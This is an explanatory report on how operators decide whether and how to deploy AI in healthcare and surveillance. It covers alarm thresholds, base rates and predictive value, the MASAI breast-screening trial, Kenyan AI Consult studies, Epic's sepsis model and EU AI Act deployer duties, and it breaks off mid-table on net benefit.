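# Deciding where and how to deploy AI in healthcare and surveillance: the choices operators face and why they have no single correct answer

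## What a deployment decision consists of and whom it affects

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use on real people. Hospitals deploy software that searches patient records for early signs of illness. Police forces deploy cameras that compare passing faces with pictures of wanted people, and some shops do the same with suspected shoplifters. Each organisation has to decide whether to switch the system on, how readily it should raise an alarm, who checks the alarms, and which people it covers. Two hospitals with identical software can get quite different results for their patients if they make these choices differently.

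When a hospital deploys a sepsis alarm, it affects patients, nurses, managers and the supplier, who do not all want the same alarm. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill quickly, and early treatment helps. The software reads each patient's record (temperature, heart rate, blood results), computes a score, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a set level. An alert may get antibiotics to a patient with sepsis hours sooner, but it may also lead to needless blood tests and antibiotics, which have side effects, for a patient without it. The alarm can help nurses catch cases they would have missed, but every alert interrupts them, and a nurse who dismisses a correct one will have to explain herself. Managers hope for fewer deaths, and they have to pay for the system and bear the risk of a lawsuit. The supplier stands to gain a fee and a customer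 it can show to other hospitals, but it risks a public failure.

Such alarms have caused problems in practice. In 2025 researchers held three online focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on these discussions and lists the sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, as a deployment failure. Poor testing across different settings led to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alarms, and to distrust that extended to future AI tools. Nineteen people, with only three in one of the groups, are too few to show how common this is. Stronger evidence comes from researchers who tested the model on patient records and found that it performed worse than Epic had reported. Still, the distrust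 matters to any hospital because it may lead staff to dismiss a better tool later.

### The people and organisations involved

The *operator* is the organisation that decides to deploy an AI system and sets how it is used. In the sepsis case, the operator is the hospital, not the nurse who reviews the alerts. The *developer* is the organisation that builds or supplies the system. A *reviewer* is the clinician, officer or other person who checks an AI output before anyone acts on it. An *affected person* is anyone whose treatment, liberty, privacy or work the system changes, whether or not they use it. These roles can overlap. The nurse who reviews alerts is also an affected person because the alerts change her work, and a hospital that writes its own software is both operator and developer.

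It can easily become unclear which role is responsible for what. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the phrase "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody is clearly responsible for buying, testing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI, and it includes the Epic model among the documented cases. The phrase means that hospitals and suppliers do not always assign these duties or carry them out, not that no law applies. The Houston participants disagreed about whether the clinician should take full responsibility when an AI tool contributes to an error in care.

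A setting is *high-stakes* when the system can do serious, hard-to-reverse harm to people who did not choose it. For example, a patient can die if a system misses their sepsis, and they had no say in which software the hospital bought. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, uses similar tests. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, an annotated copy of one part of the Act, sets out what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to one of the Act's lists of high-risk systems. The criteria include the intensity of the harm, whether people can reasonably opt out, how much power the operator has over them, and how easily anyone can correct the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to correct. The Commission must also consider the size and likelihood of the benefit. A sepsis alarm is high-stakes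 partly because a good one would save lives, so being high-stakes is not in itself a reason to leave it off.

### The choices, in order

An operator makes seven choices, roughly in this sequence.

1. It decides whether to deploy the system at all, knowing that people can suffer from a bad system and also from the absence of a good one.
2. It sets the *threshold*, the score above which the system raises an alert or returns a match.
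3. It decides what division of errors between groups it will accept, if the system misses more cases among women than among men, say, or wrongly flags more Black people than white people.
4. It decides how much to leave to human reviewers, including how long they get for each alert and whether they may overrule it.
5. It fixes the scope of use, meaning which wards or streets, which people and what purpose, and in face recognition also the *watchlist*, the set of face images with which the software compares each passer-by.
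6. It decides what to tell affected people and whether they can refuse.
7. It accepts, negotiates or rejects the terms set by the developer, which may rule out some uses altogether.

In practice, these choices affect one another and aren't always made in order. A low threshold produces more alerts, so the second choice partly determines how many reviewers the hospital needs under the fourth. The developer's terms may rule out options before the operator has considered them. Some choices are also made by default. If a hospital never discusses the threshold, for example, it uses the one the supplier set.

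### Why most alarms for a rare condition are false

Much of the disagreement about thresholds comes down to four numbers. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are developing sepsis, and an alarm that is right about 90% of the people who have it and 90% of the people who do not. (The figures are invented.)

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |
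| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of true cases in the population the system is applied to, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags, 18 out of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, 882 out of 980, also 90%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases, 18 out of 116, or about 16%.

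So more than five alerts in six are false, from an alarm that most people would call good. The reason is that patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 49 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group is bigger than nine tenths of a very small one. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A sepsis alarm with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity produces more false alerts than true ones whenever fewer than 10% of patients develop sepsis. In an intensive care unit where 20% do, the same alarm would produce 180 true alerts and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 69%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not, since sicker patients have different records. Even if they do, a PPV measured in one hospital is a poor guide to the PPV in another.

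Raising specificity to 99% cuts the false alerts in the table from 98 to about 10 and raises PPV to roughly 65%. For very rare targets, though, even 99% is far too low. If 100,000 people walk past a station camera and ten of them are on the watchlist, a system with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity still gives the police about 100 wrong matches along with nine correct ones.

Sales material tends to give overall accuracy, which hides all of this. The alarm in the table is correct for 900 patients out of 1,000, while an alarm that never sounded would be correct for 980.

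The alarm is still useful, because it lets a nurse find 18 of the 20 cases by checking 116 patients instead of everyone. Whether the 98 needless checks are acceptable depends on what a check involves. A second look at a chart takes a few minutes, while a wrong match at the station may lead police to stop and question someone in front of a crowd.

### Mistakes, trade-offs and dilemmas

People who object to a deployment may be objecting to quite different things, and the remedy depends on which.

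A *mistake* is a choice made when a better option was available. Suppose a sepsis alarm keeps sounding for patients whom doctors are already treating for sepsis. The alerts take up nurses' time and help no patient, so the hospital should silence them, and nobody has a reason to object. Better engineering or more attention fixes a mistake. Clear examples are rarer than one might expect. Switching on an alarm without first testing it on the hospital's own past records is usually a mistake, but testing takes time, and meanwhile some patients go without an alarm that might have helped them.

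In a *trade-off*, more of one good means less of another. Suppose the hospital lowers its alarm threshold, which raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% but cuts specificity from 90% to 80%. The alarm now catches 19 of the 20 cases instead of 18, so one more patient gets early treatment, but false alerts double from 98 to 196. Doctors and nurses may disagree about whether this is worthwhile, but they broadly agree on what counts (patients' health, staff time) and could settle on an acceptable number of false alerts for each extra case caught.

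A *normative dilemma* is a trade-off in which each option leaves a serious moral claim unmet and there is no agreed ranking of the claims. Suppose a police force is considering face recognition at a railway station to find men wanted for violent assaults. If it switches the cameras on, the software scans thousands of people who are not suspected of anything, and commuters cannot avoid it without giving up the train. If it leaves them off, one of the wanted men may attack someone whom the police could have protected. Better software would reduce wrongful stops but would not resolve a commuter's objection to being scanned at all. Some philosophers would call the two moral claims incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both, though this is disputed.

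There is no sharp line between a trade-off and a dilemma. The hospital's threshold involves a trade-off between lives saved and minutes spent on false alerts, but it also raises a question of fairness if the extra false alerts fall mostly on one group of patients. Adding up lives and minutes can't settle that question. Operators may also be tempted to describe every problem as a dilemma, especially if they skipped testing and would much rather discuss hard ethical questions than that omission.

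### The deployer's role in EU law

The AI Act calls the operator a "deployer". The European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, *Article 3*, describes a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The Act calls the developer a "provider", and uses "operator" more broadly to cover providers, manufacturers, importers and distributors as well as deployers. A hospital that builds a sepsis alarm and puts it into service for its own use under its own name is both a provider and a deployer, and has the duties of both. A hospital that buys the software instead may still take on a provider's duties, because a deployer can become a provider under Article 25, as the law firm Taylor Wessing points out. This can happen if the hospital substantially modifies a high-risk system.

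The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what a deployer of a high-risk system must do. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data suits the system's purpose and represents the people concerned. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them, and public authorities may not use a system that should be in the EU's database but isn't. A separate article requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The duty to tell people that a system is helping to make decisions about them covers only the uses listed in Annex III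 of the EU's AI Act, such as law enforcement, so it would not apply to a sepsis alarm that counted as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date applies to police systems and the later one to medical devices. A sepsis alarm will therefore probably fall under the 2028 date, but some systems are harder to classify. Emergency triage software, for example, is on the Annex III list, but under the Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission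 drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, it may also qualify as a medical device.

The delay happened because companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards that did not yet exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. National authorities were also late in setting up their part of the system.

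The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private shop that installs face recognition in 2027 and never significantly alters it could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, while a competitor that waits until 2028 could not. This rewards early buyers, which seems odd for a law about risk.

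Parts of the Act already apply to operators. Its bans have applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists among them real-time face recognition by police in public places, though the law allows narrow exceptions. Transparency rules, which cover chatbots and deepfakes among other things, have applied since August 2026. Deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before the 2026 amendments they had to ensure it. The same amendments let deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The hospital with the sepsis alarm must also comply with data protection law now, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

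## Whether to deploy at all: the harm of acting early and the harm of waiting

An AI system that misses some cancers may still be worth using, because doctors working without it miss some too. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists read about 53,000 women's scans in the ordinary way. Over the next two years, 93 of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer after a scan that had looked clear. In a group of the same size whose radiologists used AI, the number was 82. A manager deciding whether to buy the system needs to compare those 82 cases with what would have happened to the same women without AI, because refusing to buy it can also harm patients.

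### The MASAI trial

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of two ways of reading a mammogram. They did this between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19 of the women. The standard way is double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the software never cleared anyone by itself.

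The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due (or within two years, if no further scan is due). These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The rates below come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carried the Lancet's press text.

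| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes all three analyses of the same trial. In the two earlier ones, radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, an increase of 29%. Neither that increase nor the higher sensitivity is likely to be due to chance.

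The fall in interval cancers is less certain. The Lancet's press text presents it as a 12% reduction due to AI, and a Barcelona radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called it clinically relevant. But MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand, here 20%. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, hence the 12%. Its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method passed because 1.18 is below 1.20, but establishing a reduction would require the whole interval to lie below 1.00. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

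The design was reasonable, because a health service short of radiologists gains from doing 44% less reading even if no extra woman benefits. But choosing a 20% margin involves a value judgement that is easy to overlook. At a rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, it means tolerating up to about 350 more per million women in return for the time saved.

### Why finding more cancers may not be a benefit

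*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The woman gains nothing from the diagnosis but may have surgery or radiotherapy because of it. Neither she nor her doctor can tell that her cancer was harmless.

The counts in the table show why the question is open. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the following two years. That leaves 65 more cancers in the AI group, although the two groups were chosen at random and should develop about the same number. Some of the excess may be chance. Some must be cancers that AI helped to find early, as screening is meant to do, and that would otherwise have appeared at the next screening or later. The rest are overdiagnosis, and two years of follow-up cannot distinguish them from the early finds. The next screening round would help, since early finds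 should leave fewer cancers to discover in the AI group.

Sensitivity doesn't help here, because every overdiagnosed cancer counts as a successful detection. If all 65 cancers were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to 77%.

That extreme is unlikely. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and treats this as a sign of real benefit. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the usual worry in overdiagnosis. But some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to matter, and Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

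### What a delay would cost

Suppose a country screens a million women without AI for one round. If the true effect equals MASAI's point estimate, the delay would lead to about 210 more interval cancers, because the rate would be 1.76 per 1,000 women instead of 1.55. Many women survive an interval cancer, so the number of additional deaths would be lower.

For the same million women, the confidence interval runs from about 620 fewer interval cancers to about 320 more. Although this range includes zero, 210 fewer is still the best single guess, and for someone who started with no view either way, the trial's figures make it about 80% likely that AI lowers the rate at least slightly. A country has to read the scans somehow, so it can't wait for certainty before choosing a method.

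Screening would also find about 1,400 more cancers among the million women, an unknown share of them harmless, and radiologists would do roughly 880,000 fewer readings, which could shorten the wait for other patients. But there are also harms that a two-year trial can't show, such as overtreatment, radiologists' gradual loss of unaided skill, and failures on other equipment. Nobody has put numbers on these harms, so people tend to leave them out of the calculation.

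A country also cannot assume that it would get the Swedish result, because the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. AI was also associated with higher cancer detection elsewhere. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports an increase from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens in Denmark's programme, and 6.7 with AI against 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women, but neither programme assigned women at random. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, combines MASAI with two other prospective studies but advises against using the combined figure, because the studies addressed different questions.

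### Where clinicians are scarce

The case for acting early looks stronger where present care is worse. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). In Kenya, much primary care comes from clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns.

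Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. In January 2025 it gave half its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The tool checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, or red for a warning. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before going on, but still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned, within each of 15 clinics, to work with or without the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that the panel saw a treatment error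 in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so there was a lot of room for improvement in both groups.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the panel, and two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The panel saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so part of the gain may be better record-keeping. Patients reported little difference about a week later, when 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. Chance could explain that gap, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

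A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, again assigning clinicians at random. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the direction, giving an odds ratio of 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. This means the tool might prevent as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one extra. Expert reviewers again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes, but neither study showed that patients did better.

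This may be because most people who visit a clinic recover anyway. One of the trial's researchers told NPR (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Penda also had alternatives to AI. Korom and colleagues report that earlier, simple automatic reminders, together with other quality-improvement work, had raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. A clinic should compare an AI tool with cheap measures like these as well as with doing nothing. AI Consult is also cheap, at about four US cents per patient.

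### Causing harm and allowing it

The main argument for early use is that an operator should do whatever it expects will save the most lives or prevent the most illness, and that a month's delay counts as a harm even when the benefit is uncertain. One objection is that expectations about new technology are often too high, as they were for Epic's sepsis model.

A deeper objection is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that illustrate the disagreement. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of AI Consult. They found harmful advice from the AI in 115 visits, and in 67 cases it reached the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, a danger in the clinician's first notes was absent from the final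 version.

On a simple count the tool comes out ahead, 118 to 67. But the tool introduced the 67 dangers, while the 118 were there already. Most people accept some distinction of this kind, which is why they think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five others with the organs. If harm that a clinic introduces counts for more than about 1.8 times as much as harm it fails to remove, the balance tips against the tool. (The dangers were surely not all equally serious, so the ratio is only an illustration.)

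The best answer is that a hospital or clinic, unlike a bystander, has taken on a duty to its patients. A passer-by who doesn't jump into a river to rescue a child has arguably only allowed a death, but a lifeguard who stays in her chair has failed at her job. Keeping the old method is also something a clinic does. These points make the harm of waiting more like the harm of acting early, but not quite equivalent, since a lifeguard's duty doesn't obviously extend to trying out unproven equipment on swimmers.

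It also matters who bears the risk. In breast screening, the women who could benefit are also the ones who could be harmed, so before her scan each has reason to prefer whichever method is safer overall. But when police use a face recognition camera at a station, the people they wrongly stop are mostly not the people the camera protects, so it is harder to justify the harm by the benefit.

### Whether the choice can be undone, and whom the evidence covers

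Another argument for waiting is that a hospital can always start using AI later but may not be able to go back once it has. In *Lund University's AI support in breast cancer screening*, the leader of the MASAI trial says that starting is basically a matter of adding software to existing IT systems, and that many Swedish regions have already begun. Stopping could be much harder. If a health service doesn't replace retiring radiologists because AI has lightened the workload, it can't restore double reading in a few weeks. Expectations of doctors also shift. In *When Medical AI Works Well*, the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026) argues that doctors who depart from an AI recommendation may have to justify themselves in a way that doctors who follow it do not.

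Supporters of early use can reply that a missed cancer is not reversible either, and that hospitals do drop AI tools. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that American health systems have abandoned products such as a virtual navigator for patients and cameras meant to prevent falls. But some of these tools were easy to drop because patients had ignored them or Epic's own software had made them redundant. A screening service that wants to be able to stop using AI has to keep some spare radiologists for a while, and so give up part of the saving.

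The third argument for waiting is that the studies left some people out. MASAI collected no information on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether all groups benefited equally. Penda's clinics are private and urban, and already had regular audits and feedback, so a rural public clinic might see more benefit or more harm. Sánchez searched in three languages and found no eligible study from Latin America. But research goes mostly to places that already have good care, so a rule of "no deployment without local evidence" would make patients in poorly studied countries wait longest, unless someone pays for the studies.

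### Victims with names and victims without

NPR describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow signal prompted the clinical officer to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The boy is an identified beneficiary, but the 210 women in the calculation of the harm of waiting are statistical, because even afterwards no one could say which women with interval cancers would have avoided them without the delay.

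People usually feel more strongly about identified victims than statistical ones, and hospitals also have a practical reason to treat them differently. A woman whose cancer a single radiologist missed can point to the second reader she didn't get, and she can sue, whereas a woman whose cancer two radiologists missed is unlikely to know that AI might have found it. This gives managers a reason to wait that has little to do with how many women are harmed. That reason is hard to defend ethically, because statistical victims are just as real. The best defence is that a hospital owes the particular patient an explanation, and telling her that average outcomes improved is a poor one.

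The first Penda study came close to identifying a specific patient harmed by the lack of an AI tool. For clinicians without access to AI Consult, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have given. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, later died, and the log contained several red alerts recommending a closer look at the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues judged that the death might have been preventable. But about 40% of visits in that group ended with an unresolved red alert, so the case looks clearer in hindsight than it was. An infant also died in the group whose clinicians had the tool. The software had produced red alerts in that case too, but the clinician may never have seen them.

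### What hospitals refuse, and starting in stages

Hospitals rarely make a single decision for or against AI. In October 2026, Bruce's *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* described tools that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham in Boston, Reid Health and elsewhere had refused to deploy. But Mass General Brigham also tries out AI tools, monitors how they perform in real use and then decides which to extend to the whole system, according to MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling*.

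Whether a tool works autonomously seems to affect whether operators deploy it. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, from *Becker's Hospital Review*, describes a survey in which 62.5% of health system leaders named misinterpreted data as the top risk of AI working without human oversight, and 75% said they relied on people to validate its output. Every percentage reported is a multiple of 12.5%, so the sample may have been tiny. Still, caution about autonomous tools fits the evidence, because a clinician remained in charge in both MASAI and the Penda studies. Refusing such tools would do the most harm where patients have no clinician to see.

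Deploying in stages partly avoids the choice between acting and waiting. A hospital can first run the system without showing clinicians its output, then give it to a randomly chosen half of them, and extend it only if results are good. Some patients get the possible benefit early, fewer face the possible harm, and the hospital learns which is larger. Random choice is also fair as long as nobody knows which group will do better. Once the hospital has good reason to think the system saves lives, withholding it from half the patients becomes hard to justify, so the hospital needs to decide before the trial what result would end it.

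This only works if the operator measures honestly, and many are not ready to. UPMC (2026), a Pittsburgh health system, and KLAS Research surveyed more than two dozen health system leaders and found significant gaps in how hospitals validate AI and judge its success. Operators can also judge their own tools too leniently. Penda's own team audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. If harmful advice had been as common as the later review of 2024 records found, an audit of that size would find none by chance only about once in 3,000 tries. Either the reviewers applied different standards, or the tool or its use had changed.

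Staged trials are also slow compared with the technology. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported interval cancers in 2026. At the rate the Kenyan trial enrolled patients, reaching 139,000 would take more than three years. OpenAI had released more capable models than GPT-4o before the first Penda study was published. An operator that insists on proof of better patient outcomes may therefore get it only for a version that nobody uses any more. Penda could swap in a newer model without rebuilding the tool, but it would then have to decide how much of the old evidence still applied.

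## Where to set the alarm threshold: missed cases against false alerts

In 2024 Mass General Brigham ran the current version of Epic's sepsis model for more than five months without showing staff the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an alarm threshold of 9 out of 100 would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, but 89% of the patients flagged would not have had sepsis. A higher threshold would have caught only 60% of cases, but the share of false flags would have fallen to 80%. With the same software, the hospital has to choose between missing more cases and raising more false alerts.

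### From a score to an alert

Every 15 minutes, Epic's model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using dozens of items from their record, and an alert appears if the score reaches the hospital's threshold. Patients developing sepsis tend to score higher than other patients, but the two groups' scores overlap. Some people with early sepsis have fairly normal results, and many people without it have a fever and a racing heart, so no threshold separates the two groups completely.

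Researchers usually measure the overlap with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, it can help a hospital choose between two models but not decide where to set the alarm.

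For that, the hospital needs counts. Mass General Brigham had 198,494 visits, 5,832 of them with sepsis, and the percentages that Dutta and colleagues report imply roughly these numbers:

| | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold (60% sensitivity) | 3,500 | 2,330 | 14,000 |
| Threshold of 9 (82% sensitivity) | 4,810 | 1,030 | 37,200 |

Lowering the threshold to 9 catches about 1,300 more cases and adds about 23,000 false alerts, or 18 for each extra case. The overall ratio at a threshold of 9 is less than 8 false alerts per case caught, which understates the effect of lowering the threshold. The easy cases are caught first, so each further case brings more false alerts than the last.

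Some rules for picking a threshold contain an unstated judgement about how many false alerts are as bad as one missed case. Dutta and colleagues highlighted a threshold of 9 because it gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. A common rule of this kind maximises the sum of the two percentages. But at Mass General Brigham, one percentage point of sensitivity is 58 patients with sepsis, while one point of specificity is about 1,930 patients without it. A hospital that weights the two points equally therefore treats one missed case as being as bad as 33 false alerts. That ratio may be sensible, but the hospital would have adopted it without discussion.

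Another common rule is to flag anyone whose probability of having the condition is at least one half. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes this as a convention, which makes sense if missed cases and false alerts are equally harmful and the model is correctly specified. For sepsis, the rule would not flag a patient with a 45% chance of a deadly illness. It would also leave Mass General Brigham with no alarm, because fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at every threshold.

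### Two versions of the Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model flagged about 38 stays for each one in which the alarm might have helped.

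One likely reason is that the first version included antibiotics in its inputs, so it partly detected what doctors already suspected. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment began. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a 2026 meta-analysis that found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

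The second version, released in 2022, is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that used it. For comparison, they set the threshold in each system at the score that caught 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
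|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False alerts per case caught | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The second version beat the first in all four systems. At the same sensitivity, the first version's PPV was 7% to 14%. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital can't copy another's threshold. If Michigan used Emory's 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory used Michigan's 14, it would get many more false alerts. Each system had trained the model on its own past patients, and the patients differ too. Sepsis that begins in hospital, in people who are already very ill, is harder to predict than sepsis that brings someone to the emergency department. PPV also depends on how common sepsis is.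 MetroHealth had the highest AUROC in the table but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

No threshold helps patients who have no usable score. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to 42%, although doctors may already have been treating many of them.

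According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### What one caught case is worth

Tufts Medicine, which has three hospitals in the Boston area, ran the second version silently from August to October 2024. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 stays using a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point. The number of false alerts below is calculated from their reported specificity of 87.6%.

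| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,830 | 4,480 |
| No alert | 399 | 27,072 | 27,471 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

In the 650 cases caught, the alert came a median of two hours before sepsis began. The other 399 cases had no advance alert. The hospital would have had 5.9 false alerts for every case caught.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the *exchange rate between errors*, which is how many false alerts an operator will accept to avoid one missed case. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, use it to put both errors on one scale, much as a wine importer converts euros into dollars before working out a profit. Their formula is:

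Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of cases caught, FP is the number of false alerts and n is the number of patients. The *threshold probability*, p, is the lowest probability of sepsis at which the hospital thinks acting is worthwhile. It expresses a preference and is different from the score of 25 at which the alarm sounds.

The fraction p/(1 − p) comes from setting the expected gain from acting equal to the expected loss. For a patient with probability p of developing sepsis, acting helps if she develops it and does some harm if she doesn't, so the expected gain and loss are equal when p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = harm ÷ benefit. If the hospital would accept nine false alerts to catch one case, the harm of a false alert is a ninth of the benefit of a catch, and the threshold p is 10%.

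For Tufts, the formula gives these results:

| p | False alerts accepted per case | Net benefit per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | +14 |
| 10% | 9 | +7 |
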